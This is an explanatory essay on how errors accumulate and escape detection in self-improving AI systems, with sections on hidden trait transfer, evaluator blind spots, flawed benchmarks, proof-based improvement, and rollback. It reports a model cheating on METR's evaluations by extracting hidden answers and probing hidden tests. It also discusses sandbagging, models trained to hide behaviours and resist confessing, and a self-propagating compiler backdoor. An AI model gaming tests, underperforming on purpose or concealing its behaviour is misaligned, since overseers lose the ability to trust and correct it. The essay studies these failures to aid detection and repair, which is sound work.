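A self-improving system would probably filter its synthetic data before using them, which amounts to raising d. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses filtering by an imperfect verifier in a simple statistical model. Such filtering can produce real improvement in the short term, depending on the verifier's bias, how strictly it filters and how much data there are. If the verifier is inherited too, repeated filtering could favour the same mistakes in every generation.

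### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Model collapse leaves traces in the outputs, even if a weak test misses them, but other faults can pass through data in which people see nothing wrong. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the work in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. The researchers gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a love of owls, and had it generate unrelated material, such as sequences of numbers. They then filtered out any reference to the trait and trained a "student" copy of the original model on what was left. The student acquired the trait, and the effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning, and when the trait was misalignment (a tendency towards harmful behaviour).

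van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the number experiment and extended it to politicians. One student, built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, mentioned Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a control student trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher. They also trained a simple classifier to tell a teacher's numbers from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, so that check would not have caught the problem.

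The effect is uneven, though. In the same study, Mistral's Ministral-8B picked up almost nothing, and Qwen students trained on numbers from teachers that loved dogs, tigers or elephants became less likely to name those animals. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest unchanged. That can't be the whole explanation, since Tang, Anand and Paulo also produced the effect in a small model by training all its parameters (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026). They also found that the frequencies of the numbers alone carried 40% to 92% of the effect in models of this type, so the signal may sometimes be simple enough for a better check to find.

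Useful abilities can pass from one model to another in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student trained on a teacher's answers to ordinary instructions counted letters with 59.8% accuracy, 32.5 points above the base model. A self-improving system that blocked all such hidden transfer to keep faults from spreading might therefore lose some of its gains too.

### Ten generations of a hidden trait

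Most of these experiments stop after one student. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) continued for ten generations in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*. They taught three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer owls and used each to start a chain. Every later model was a fresh copy of the original, trained only on numbers generated by its predecessor. When asked to choose an animal, the three teachers mentioned owls in every answer, the first generation in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth in 21.1%. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

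Vo and colleagues also measured how far each model's internal activity had shifted towards the teachers'. This shift faded more slowly than the behaviour, and at generation ten it was still 57.5% as strong as in the teachers, by the main measure. When they removed the standard instructions used in training, the tenth-generation models mentioned no owls at all, so a test of behaviour in that setting would have missed the fault. The shift was still there for every question. Adding the same shift to the original model, also without those instructions, made it mention owls in about 19% of its answers.

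The trace lost about 4.5% of its strength per generation between generations one and five, but only 1.5% per generation after that. The strength of one trait is not a count of errors, so these figures can't be used directly in the error-load model, but they suggest that errors may not fade quickly on their own. If each generation added five errors and the removal rate were 1.5%, the load would approach about 333 errors.

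The evidence is narrow, because Vo and colleagues followed a single harmless trait and chose two of their three chains because most of the teachers' output passed the filter. Among eight teachers that differed only in their random starting conditions, the share of output that passed ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. When almost nothing passed, as in one further chain, the trait did not reach the later models.

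In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) studied whether traits grow when new models are repeatedly trained on the previous ones' writing. They gave models one of seven traits, including flattery and superstitious optimism. When each cycle restarted from the original model, traits mostly faded or stayed the same. In one group of 270 trials, only 12 showed clear growth. With enough data, a trait could persist for at least 20 cycles.

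Traits grew reliably only when each model kept its predecessor's parameters and learned to prefer its predecessor's answers to the original model's. A system that improves itself continuously may work more like this than like the experiments in which each model started afresh. But models usually became less coherent as a trait grew, and one superstitious model ended up replying almost entirely in emojis. An evaluator would probably reject such a model. A trait that persists without growing is harder to catch, and the error-load model requires only that traits persist.

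### Changing the base model

Hidden traits pass from teacher to student most easily when both start from the same base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that a trait corresponds to a particular direction in a model's internal activity, and that shifting in that direction also makes the model slightly better at predicting the teacher's unrelated output. The student therefore learns the shift and acquires the trait. The direction depends partly on the individual model, so the same shift improves prediction less in a different one.

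Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between different base models in most of their attempts. Tang and colleagues showed that a shared base isn't strictly necessary, at least in small models. They looked at students that ended up with a stronger preference for the target animal than any control student. The median increase was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student came from the same model, 6.0 when they shared only their starting parameters, and 0.8 when both the starting parameters and the order of the training data differed. A few mismatched pairs showed much larger increases, including one of 61 points.

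Experiments with larger models show a similar gap. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), students trained on a million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. Qwen students named cats in 57% to 80% of their answers, but a student built on Meta's Llama did so in only a few percent. In *Beyond Owls*, the letter-counting ability did not transfer at all to a student with a different base model.

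A self-improving system could therefore shed many inherited traits by occasionally training a successor on a new base model, though this would be expensive. It would also have to choose the successor's training text carefully, because that text would probably include its own writing and could pass the traits on again. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites work by Draganov and colleagues in which traits passed between different model families through ordinary text.

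Repair might take less work if the system could find hidden traits without knowing what to look for. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes a method that compares how different training datasets change a student's parameters. A trait from the teacher should push the parameters in a similar direction whatever the data are about, so a component common to all the changes can reveal it. This would raise d for faults that produce a common component, but a different bug in each generation's code would not produce one.

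## Why would the system's own tests miss the error?

In the error-load model, the removal rate d was a given number. In practice, d depends on the evaluator, because a system can repair only the errors it detects. An evaluator can miss an error even if every test it runs is sound, and sometimes the tests themselves are flawed.

### Small effects need large samples

A system can test whether a change has helped by playing games against its previous version. If the two versions are equally good and there are no draws, the measured win rate over n games has a standard error of 0.5/√n. At the usual 95% confidence level, a win rate counts as better than even if it is at least 1.96 standard errors above 50%. A measured win rate of 51% reaches that threshold at about 9,600 games, since (1.96 × 0.5/0.01)² = 9,604. A win rate of 50.5% needs four times as many, or about 38,400.

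Turchin and Denkenberger make a similar point about chess programs. They suggest that confirming a 1% improvement takes more than 10,000 games, giving the example of 5,050 wins and 4,950 losses. That result is weak evidence of improvement, because the standard error over 10,000 games is 50 wins, so 5,050 wins is only one standard error above even. A program playing an equally strong opponent would do at least that well about 16% of the time.

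Even 9,600 games would often fail to reveal a real improvement. If the new version's true win rate is 51%, its measured rate will fall below 51% about half the time, and the evaluator will reject it. Detecting four out of five such improvements takes about 19,600 games per test. Small losses are just as hard to detect. A silent error that lowers the win rate by 0.1 percentage points would take about 960,000 games to show up at the 95% level. A system could adopt forty errors of that size, one at a time, and lose about four percentage points without any single test revealing a problem.

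Useless changes can also pass by luck. At this threshold, a change with no effect has a 2.5% chance of looking like an improvement, so a system that tries 1,000 such changes will adopt about 25 of them. A stricter threshold would admit fewer of them, but the system would need even more games to recognize real improvements.

Computers can quickly test a chess program over a million games, but testing takes much longer when each trial is a long research project or when a fault rarely causes trouble. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in N hours, an evaluator needs about 3N hours without a failure. If N is a billion, that is about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical testing can't feasibly establish the reliability of such software. An AI developer could run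 a million copies at once and finish in about four months, but the result would be valid only if the test conditions matched real use. The developer would also have to restart the count with every generation, because each new version is a different program.

### No single scale of ability

A large sample doesn't help if the evaluator measures the wrong thing. When a change affects what a system can do, the evaluator has to decide how much each ability counts. Yampolskiy asks, for example, how an evaluator should compare a program that is better at chess with one that is better at poker. He argues that no change is strictly an improvement, because a gain in one area always brings a loss in another. That claim is too strong, since a change that produces the same outputs in half the time is better for almost any purpose.

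An average can hide a serious loss. If a change raises nine abilities by 2 points each and lowers the tenth by 10, the average rises by 0.8 points, so the evaluator accepts the change. After five such changes, the average is 4 points higher and the tenth ability is 50 points lower. If that ability is finding mistakes in its own code, the system has become much worse at something every later generation needs.

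Majumdar (2026) makes this argument more formally in *The Relativity of AGI*, defining general intelligence relative to a particular mix of tasks and arguing that no definition can be independent of the mix. In this framework, even a tiny change in the mix can add tasks on which the system's performance collapses, so that it no longer qualifies as generally intelligent. A self-improving system changes its own mix of tasks as it takes on harder problems, so passing the tests at generation 10 may be weak evidence of how well it will perform at generation 30.

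Measuring ability above the tester's own level is even harder, and Yampolskiy calls it an unsolved problem. Once a system surpasses every human expert, nobody can write harder exam questions and be sure of the answers. The system could attempt problems whose solutions are easy to check, make predictions and wait for the outcomes, or compete against its predecessors. But a contest between two versions shows only which is stronger, and if both have the same weakness, the contest may never reveal it because neither version exploits it.

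### Evaluators that make the same mistakes

A separately built evaluator might detect weaknesses that the system's own tests miss. Engineers hoped for a similar benefit from N-version programming, in which several people write separate programs for the same task and the majority output is used. If three programs each fail on one input in 1,000, and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a million.

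In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for an anti-missile program that had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared their outputs with those of a 28th program, an earlier version of which had already been tested on several million cases.

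Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on more than 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of those tests.

Voting would still have helped a lot. The published counts imply that a single program was wrong on about 700 tests in a million, while at least two programs in a group of three would have been wrong on about 37 in a million, averaged over all possible trios. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have been wrong on only about 1 test in a million. An engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the error rate of voting more than thirtyfold.

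Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the program used. More than one student overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. The 200 acceptance tests had missed every fault. One of the faults caused 607 failures in a million tests, and 200 random tests would miss a fault that rare about 89% of the time.

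The shared faults were generally more obscure than the others. Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and ordinary testing may catch one-off mistakes more easily than mistakes that many programmers make, so the common ones remain. If the same is true of a self-improving system, each round of testing would remove errors its evaluator can detect, and a growing share of the remaining errors would be undetectable to it.

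Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of these critics had described it inaccurately. Knight and Leveson had themselves warned that the result might not extend to other programs.

Language models also tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. Among 349 models on a leaderboard with more answer choices per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did pairs of highly accurate models, even after the researchers accounted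 for shared companies and architectures.

Suppose a model that is right about 80% of questions grades other models, using its own answers as the answer key. It will give an exact copy of itself 100% and a perfect system 80%. When Kim and colleagues used real models' answers in this way, the judges tended to overrate models less accurate than themselves and underrate more accurate ones. An evaluator inherited from an earlier generation could therefore reject a successor because the successor is more accurate.

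Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models judge other models' written answers. All nine scored models higher when their responses to multiple-choice versions of the questions were more like the judge's own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. They also report that models' mistakes have become more alike as the models have become more capable. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Some of the outcomes may have been in the models' training data, which makes these figures harder to interpret.

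*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects that such comparisons depend on what counts as independence. If some questions are simply harder, two models will tend to fail on the same ones even if neither has influenced the other. This is a fair criticism of claims that models agree "too much", but the evaluator misses the error in either case. The reason matters more when choosing a remedy. An evaluator trained on different data might help if two models share a blind spot because they learned from the same data, but if the question is just hard, only a better evaluator will help.

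Adding evaluators helps only with the errors they don't share. Suppose each evaluator misses 10% of faults, and half of those are faults that every evaluator misses. Two evaluators together will miss about 5.3%, and ten will still miss 5%.

### Selecting for flaws in the test

A small flaw in an evaluator can do a lot of damage once a system searches for high scores. Suppose one change in 1,000 exploits a bug in the test and scores very well without improving anything. A system that tries ten changes has about a 1% chance of finding one of these, while a system that tries 10,000 is almost certain to. It will then choose that change over any real improvement with a lower score. The bug was there from the start but had no effect until the system searched widely enough to find it. A capable system may also look for such bugs deliberately.

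Cheating already affects measurements of real models. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task did not allow. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

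The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

METR considered none of these figures robust, and concluded partly from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. A self-improving system that used the raw success rate would have counted the cheating as progress and built the next generation on it.

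METR took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI could also detect more serious problems. It said it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Models could also come to evade detection without any intention to deceive, because if an evaluator rejects every version it catches cheating, any cheating that remains will be the kind it can't detect.

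### Faults in widely used benchmarks

Tests can also contain plain mistakes, and some remain in use for years. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in August 2024, tests whether models can fix real software problems and became a standard measure of coding ability. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the models or the benchmark caused the slowdown.

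OpenAI examined the problems that models often failed, which made up 27.6% of the benchmark. At least 59.4% of these had flawed tests that rejected working solutions. That is about 16% of the whole benchmark, so a perfect programmer who had never seen the tests might score only about 84%. OpenAI also found evidence that models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training, and a model that remembered the solutions could score higher than that programmer. The apparent plateau in the models' ability was at least partly due to the flawed tests.

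OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. But when it audited that one too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Mathematics benchmarks have also had errors. In June 2026, Epoch AI released an update to FrontierMath, its collection of very hard problems, that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

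These cases show that people can find and correct faults in an evaluator, though it took OpenAI about eighteen months with SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI began with problems that models kept failing, which is a good way to find tests that reject correct work. Tests that accept faulty work let silent errors through, but people are less likely to look for such tests because the scores look fine.

### Proof instead of testing

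A system could avoid much of this by accepting a change only if it can prove that the change is an improvement. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes such a program, although nobody has built a full version. The program starts with a utility function, which is a formula for its expected success, and axioms that describe its hardware, code and environment. One part of the program works on ordinary tasks while another searches for proofs. If the search finds a proof that a rewrite would produce more utility than leaving the code alone, the program makes the rewrite. The rewrite can replace any part of the program, including the proof search.

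If a Gödel machine leaves its code alone, it keeps searching, so it has to prove that a rewrite is better than waiting for any alternative it might find later. Schmidhuber therefore argues that it can't get stuck at a local maximum. It would not adopt design A from the earlier example just because A was ahead at the time. But it also has to ignore every improvement it can't prove, and nobody knows how to write axioms that would let it work out how good an untried design could eventually become. A Gödel machine could therefore plateau early even if it contained no errors.

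Two theorems of mathematical logic also limit what proof can do, though less than some accounts suggest. Löb's theorem applies to any formal system strong enough to describe arithmetic and its own proofs. If such a system can prove "if statement P has a proof here, then P is true", it can also prove P. A system that could prove that conditional for every P could therefore prove every statement, including false ones. So no consistent system of this kind can prove that everything it proves is true.

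If a system's successor will use the same axioms to approve further changes, the system can't prove in general that the successor's proofs will be correct. Yampolskiy lists this limit as an obstacle to verifying modified versions. It doesn't rule out proofs about particular changes, such as a proof that a new sorting routine always gives the same output as the old one. A stronger set of axioms can also prove a weaker set sound, but if every generation relied on this, each successor would have to reason with weaker axioms than its predecessor.

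Under Rice's theorem, no single procedure can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. Yampolskiy takes this to mean that no one can test whether an arbitrary program is very intelligent. The theorem still allows proofs about particular programs, and Yampolskiy accepts that programs designed for a specific goal avoid the problem. Schmidhuber adds that the theorem concerns infinitely many possible inputs, while a real machine encounters only a limited number of events in its lifetime.

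Majumdar uses related arguments to conclude that no procedure for certifying general intelligence can be both sound (approving only systems that have it) and complete (approving every system that has it). Majumdar therefore considers self-improvement schemes that depend on such certificates ill-posed. But a self-improving system could manage with a sound, incomplete check, which would keep out bad successors and also reject some good ones. This is acceptable unless the check rejects so many that improvement stops.

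A proof cannot reveal a wrong specification, because it shows only that a program meets its specification. If a Gödel machine's utility function were its score on a flawed benchmark, the machine could prove that exploiting the flaw increases utility and rewrite itself to do so. Schmidhuber allows the machine to change its utility function only if the new one is provably better according to the old one, so the proof requirement could preserve the mistake indefinitely. He also notes that in some environments the machine would maximize reward by becoming "dumb", repeating one rewarding action forever and perhaps deleting its proof searcher.

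The axioms can be wrong too. Schmidhuber's guarantee assumes that they don't contradict each other. If they do, a valid proof can reach any conclusion, including that a harmful rewrite is useful.

### Is checking easier than generating?

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Nobody can factor a well-chosen 600-digit number in practice, but a laptop can check two proposed factors almost instantly by multiplying them. A Gödel machine might search for a very long time before it finds a useful proof, yet checking each step of that proof is simple. One failing input is enough to show that a program is faulty, however much work went into writing it. An evaluator could therefore be much simpler than the system it tests and still catch many of its errors.

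Language models have less of this advantage when they must judge answers from their own knowledge. Goel and colleagues found that, in this situation, larger judges' scores depended more on accuracy. In a statistical model that also accounted for similarity, the weight on the tested model's true accuracy rose from 0.51 for a Qwen2.5 judge with 7 billion parameters to 1.04 for one with 72 billion. But even the larger judge ranked two models in the wrong order. It rated a small model from its own family 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, although their actual scores on multiple-choice versions of the questions were 41% and 51%.

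A weaker evaluator can still help a stronger system. Goel and colleagues also trained strong models on answers from weaker ones. Across 12 pairs, the strong model improved more on tasks where the two models' responses differed more. A developer might therefore do better to keep several evaluators with different histories than to let each generation build the evaluator for the next.

The immediate effects of a change are much easier to check than its distant ones. An evaluator can tell whether a change makes the current version faster by running that version. To find out whether the same change leaves the system able to keep improving for another thirty generations, the evaluator may have to run all thirty or rely on a prediction.

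## Once progress stops, why is the cause hard to find, and can the system go back?

When a self-improving system stops getting better, its operators see a flat curve that could have at least five causes. The system may carry an inherited fault. Its basic design may have reached its limit, or the system may need more computing power or data. The benchmark may be saturated, meaning the best versions already score too high for it to measure further gains. The system may also be sandbagging, which means deliberately scoring below its ability.

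### Five causes of a flat curve

The operators could test for each cause in turn.

| Cause | Test | Result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Saturated benchmark | Compare recent versions on a harder benchmark with checked answers | Later versions beat earlier ones again |
| Too little compute or data | Give the same system much more of both | Improvement resumes |
| Holding back | Train a copy briefly on a few good answers to hard problems | Scores jump by more than so little training could teach |
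| Inherited fault | Develop the same design again from a version without the fault | The new line passes the plateau |
| Design ceiling | Develop a different design after the other tests fail | Only the different design passes the plateau |

Operators can distinguish between any two of the first four causes by running the test for either one. To distinguish one of these four from a design ceiling, they run the test for that cause. For example, if they suspect either a design ceiling or an inherited fault, they develop the same design again from a clean early version.

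When the operators test possible causes, the results could still mislead them. Suppose a faulty learning rule wastes half the system's computing power. Doubling the power would restart improvement, and the operators would conclude that the system had simply needed more of it. A system that deliberately underperforms on an old benchmark may do the same on a harder one. There can also be two causes, each enough to stop progress, so that removing one changes nothing while the other remains.

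The test for an inherited fault is probably the most expensive of these. It works only if the operators start from a version without the fault, so they need some idea of when the fault entered the system.

### Search by halving

Programmers can quickly find the change that broke a program. Suppose generation 0 was sound, generation 1,024 is faulty, and a single change introduced the fault. The operators first test generation 512. If it is faulty, the change came in the first half of the history; otherwise, it came in the second. Each test halves the number of changes left to check, so ten tests are enough for 1,024 generations (2¹⁰ = 1,024), and twenty are enough for a million.

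The method requires a saved copy of every ancestor the search reaches and a test that detects whether each one has the fault. If the test is right 90% of the time, the chance that all ten results are right is only 35%, and one wrong result permanently sends the search into the wrong half. Running each test five times and taking the majority result raises the chance to about 92%, as long as the test's mistakes are independent.

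Silent errors are harder to trace because the early versions show no symptom to test for. Suppose a fault enters at generation 200 but has no effect until generation 1,024. Every earlier version passes the test, so a binary search through the versions ends at generation 1,024 and wrongly identifies whatever changed there as the cause. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing AI agents, distinguishes a fault's origin from its activation, the first visible deviation, later symptoms and the final failure. A binary search finds the first of these stages that the test can detect, which may come long after the origin.

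To find out whether generation 512 has the hidden fault, the operators may have to repeat development from there to generation 1,024 and see if it stalls again. If the fault arose at generation 200, the ten tests would require about 7,900 generations of redevelopment, nearly eight times the original run. A version without the fault might also develop a new one during its test and stall, which could lead the operators to conclude wrongly that it had the original fault.

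Some changes do harm only in combination. Suppose a change at generation 100 makes the system delete memories it hasn't used recently, and a change at generation 700 makes it depend on memories it rarely uses. Halving finds generation 700, where the trouble starts, although the earlier change may be the real mistake. The operators could then apply the later change to older versions and search again, which would find the earlier change in about ten more tests. But a change written for generation 700 may not run on generation 350. Halving also fails if the decline is the sum of many losses that are each too small to detect.

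### Repairs that look like damage

Even if the operators find the fault, removing it may make the system worse. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) warned that quick successes in machine learning can bring very large maintenance costs later. One reason, which the paper calls "Changing Anything Changes Everything", is that a model combines many input signals, so changing one can alter how much weight the model should give to all the others.

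Sculley and colleagues describe a model that has adapted to a miscalibrated input. Suppose one module estimates how long tasks will take, and its estimates are always 10% too low. A planner built later learns to multiply them by 10/9, so when the module estimates 90 hours for a 100-hour task, the planner corrects this to 100. If someone then fixes the module, it estimates 100 hours and the planner raises this to about 111. An evaluator that tests the fix alone will reject it, although the system would be simpler and sounder if both parts changed together.

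The same thing can happen with several layers of correction. When engineers train a second model to correct the first, then a third to correct the second, they can reach what Sculley and colleagues call an improvement deadlock, in which making any one component more accurate makes the whole system worse. This would look like a plateau to the operators, because the evaluator would reject every such change.

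Some of the dependencies may not be recorded. Sculley and colleagues describe "undeclared consumers", systems that use a model's output without the model's owners knowing. They also warn about experimental code that stays in a program after it is no longer needed. They cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because code of this kind behaved unexpectedly.

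Sculley and colleagues recommend restricting access to a model's output and using tools that trace where data goes. Engineers can also keep a frozen copy of an old signal until they have fully checked its replacement. In the example, the planner could keep using the old estimates while new components used the corrected ones. A self-improving system could do all this more consistently than busy engineers, but it would have to start before it had any reason to look for a fault.

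### A fault with no trace in the source code

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) used a compiler to show that reading all of a program's source code won't always reveal a fault. A compiler translates the source code that people read and write into an executable that the computer runs. The C compiler is itself written in C, so each version compiles the next.

Thompson starts with a harmless case. To make the compiler accept the symbol \v for a vertical tab, a programmer first writes the tab's numerical code, 11, into the compiler's source and compiles it. The programmer can then replace the 11 in the source with \v itself, because the executable now contains the number and will pass it on. If the programmer had typed 12 by mistake, every later compiler would have inherited the 12, and nobody could have found it in the source.

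He then describes deliberately changing the compiler so that it added a password he knew whenever it compiled the Unix login program. A second change made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled a new compiler. After compiling this version once, he could delete the changes from the source, and the fault would still pass from each compiler to the next. The example shows that a search through old source code can miss a fault in the tools that build each version. It doesn't show that an accidental fault would copy itself so neatly, which is unlikely.

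Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a remedy from an idea Henry Spencer posted in 1998. Suppose a tester suspects compiler A, which was reportedly built with an older compiler, P. The tester compiles P's source code with an unrelated compiler, then uses the resulting program to compile A's source code. If the final executable matches A bit for bit, A corresponds to its source code. The rebuilt P's executable will differ from the original's because a different compiler made it, but if both do what P's source code specifies, they will turn A's source code into the same executable.

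Wheeler proved that this works under certain assumptions and demonstrated it on four compilers, including the large, widely used GCC and a small one with a malicious fault. The unrelated compiler may have bugs, but it must not contain a fault that affects the result. The compiler must also always produce the same output for the same input. A match doesn't show that the source code is right, so someone still has to read it.

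The ordinary code in a self-improving system, such as its training scripts and test programs, could go through the same check. The trained model is harder to check. Training usually involves some randomness, so an independent rebuild would produce a different model even if nothing was wrong. The operators would have to compare how the two models behave. Any difference might come from chance or from a fault in either model, and a fault in both might produce no difference.

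### How often do people and models find the cause?

Experiments with teams of AI agents give some idea of how hard diagnosis is. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) examines 184 logs of failed tasks from 127 such teams. It defines the decisive error as the earliest step that, if corrected, would have made the task succeed. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the logs and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

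Language models did poorly at the same job. The best method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time, but no method identified the decisive step more than 14.2% of the time. In one method, the model repeatedly chose which half of the remaining log contained the error. On logs from a hand-built team of agents, this found the right step 6.9% of the time at best, compared with about 4% for random guessing. The model had to judge each half by reading it, without running anything, so one wrong choice could make the search miss the error. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods that Zhang and colleagues tried failed almost every time.

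Newer models are much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, found that Anthropic's Opus 5 identified the decisive step in 50.8% of the short logs from the same collection and 35.7% of the longer ones. The second figure is rough. Every score on the longer logs is a multiple of 1/28, which suggests there were only 28 of them. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, reached 52.7% on all 184 logs with a method that first maps which steps used the results of earlier ones, then traces suspicious results back to their source.

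A model's internal activity may also contain more information about the cause than its answers do. Zheng and colleagues asked a small Qwen model for the decisive step in the short logs in three different ways, and the most accurate method was right 14.3% of the time. A simple classifier using the model's internal activity was right 47.6% of the time.

Errors in longer histories remain difficult to trace. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,140 failures in which the original error came a median of 48 steps before the end. The paper's best method found the exact step 24.1% of the time, and halving found it 3.4% of the time. People often disagree about the step too. When two annotators independently labelled the same log, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and 38.1% of pairs differed by more than 20 steps. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), experts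 agreed moderately well on the failing step, scoring 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Scores are higher when researchers plant the errors, but some of these tests are too easy. Deng and colleagues found 80.3% of the faulty steps in a sample from Who&When Pro, a benchmark with planted errors. According to *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), the agent's written reasoning stops after the planted error in one part of that benchmark, so choosing the last step with any reasoning finds the error 99.7% of the time.

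Other researchers have hidden faults in the model itself. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which failed, could query the model but had no access to its parameters or training data.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, automated this kind of search. They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and then not to admit to it. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs when the investigator could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. Most of the gain came from models that had learned the behaviour by reading documents about it. The gain largely disappeared on models that had learned from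 demonstrations and had the stronger training against confessing.

An accidental fault would come without documents describing it, so the models trained on demonstrations are probably the better comparison. Nobody would have trained the system to hide the fault, but the only sign of it might be that the system no longer improves, whereas the investigator knew that every model had some odd behaviour to find.

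### Going back to an earlier version

The operators may not need to find the fault if they can restore an earlier version that doesn't have it and develop that version differently. This is called rollback.

They could begin with a recent version and go back twice as far after each failure. If a fault entered at generation 200 and stopped progress at generation 1,024, going back 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 generations would fail every time, and restarting from generation 0 would succeed. In total, they would redevelop 2,047 generations, about a quarter of what the search by halving needed. Under this rule, the total is always less than four times the shortest rollback that would have removed the fault.

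The calculation assumes that the new line doesn't repeat the mistake. If the system adopted the fault by bad luck, perhaps because a harmful change did well in a noisy test, another run will probably avoid it. Even if each restart had a 90% chance of repeating the mistake, there would be a 65% chance that at least one of ten independent restarts avoided it. But if the evaluator consistently scores the wrong choice higher, as it did with design A in the earlier example, every restart will end on the same plateau.

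In that case, the operators have to change something besides the starting point. They could use a different evaluator or base model, or require that several designs stay in development. They could also forbid the original mistake, but only if they knew what it was. Rollback therefore works well for random errors but poorly for systematic ones, unless the operators also change the part of the process that caused them.

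A restart can also bring the fault back if the operators restore too little of the earlier system. Suppose they return to the code of generation 100 but keep the current test suite and a training set that includes text written by generation 900. A fault in either will affect the restarted system from its first generation. A full rollback would restore the model's parameters, the training data, the evaluator, the software that built each version and the settings used in every run.

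Storage is unlikely to be an obstacle. If each version took up a terabyte, all 1,024 would fill about a petabyte, which a large AI company could easily afford. Incomplete records are a more likely problem. Wheeler recommends first checking that the original process can reproduce the original compiler, and he found that it often can't, because many organizations don't record everything needed. When he and a colleague, Aaron Hatcher, worked with GCC, many attempts that they thought should have worked failed before one succeeded.

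Good records also help with diagnosis. *TelemetrySuffBench* cites a benchmark called TraceElephant, which reported gains of up to 76.5% when diagnosis used full records, including each agent's inputs, rather than outputs alone. Saving the changes a self-improving system rejected would also make sense, since one of them might have led past the plateau.

Rolling the system back can't undo changes outside it. By generation 1,024, companies and other programs may depend on its current abilities, some without the operators' knowledge. But the operators can leave the stalled system running while they develop a copy of an earlier version.

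The stalled system might help redevelop an earlier version of itself much faster than the first time, because it already has many of the improvements that worked. But any code, test or training example it passes on could also carry the fault. The operators could avoid that risk by refusing its help, but then they would have to repeat the work. To decide which help was safe to accept, they would need to know roughly where the fault was.

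## Could the system destroy itself or stop by choice instead of stalling?

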